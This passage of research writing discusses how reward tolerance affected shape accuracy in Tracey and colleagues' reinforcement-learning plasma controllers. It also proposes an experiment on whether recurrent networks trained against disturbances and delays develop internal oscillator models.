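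Tracey and colleagues varied something close to the tolerance. In their standard reward for plasma shape, the reward stopped rising once the error fell to 0.005, presumably in metres. A stricter version rewarded improvement all the way to zero and also gave less reward for larger errors. In a simple task, it cut the average shape error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. The networks were feed-forward in both cases, so they can't have gained this accuracy by developing a memory.

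In a harder task, forming a more complicated plasma, the policy usually failed to learn at all if the reward was strict from the start. The strict reward worked when Tracey and colleagues introduced it after ordinary training. An experimenter who tightens the tolerance therefore has to check that the networks still learn the task, because failed training could be the reason they lack an internal model.

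*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) trains recurrent networks to bring a moving mass to rest by pushing it. An experimenter could extend this task by adding a sinusoidal disturbance, training networks to different tolerances with and without a delay, and then disconnecting the error signal. If the linear theory carries over, networks trained without a delay should mostly reach tighter tolerances through higher gain, and their output should stop when the signal is disconnected. Networks trained with a long enough delay should keep oscillating at nearly the right frequency. With disturbances of many different frequencies, the networks would need either several oscillators or one that adjusts its frequency.
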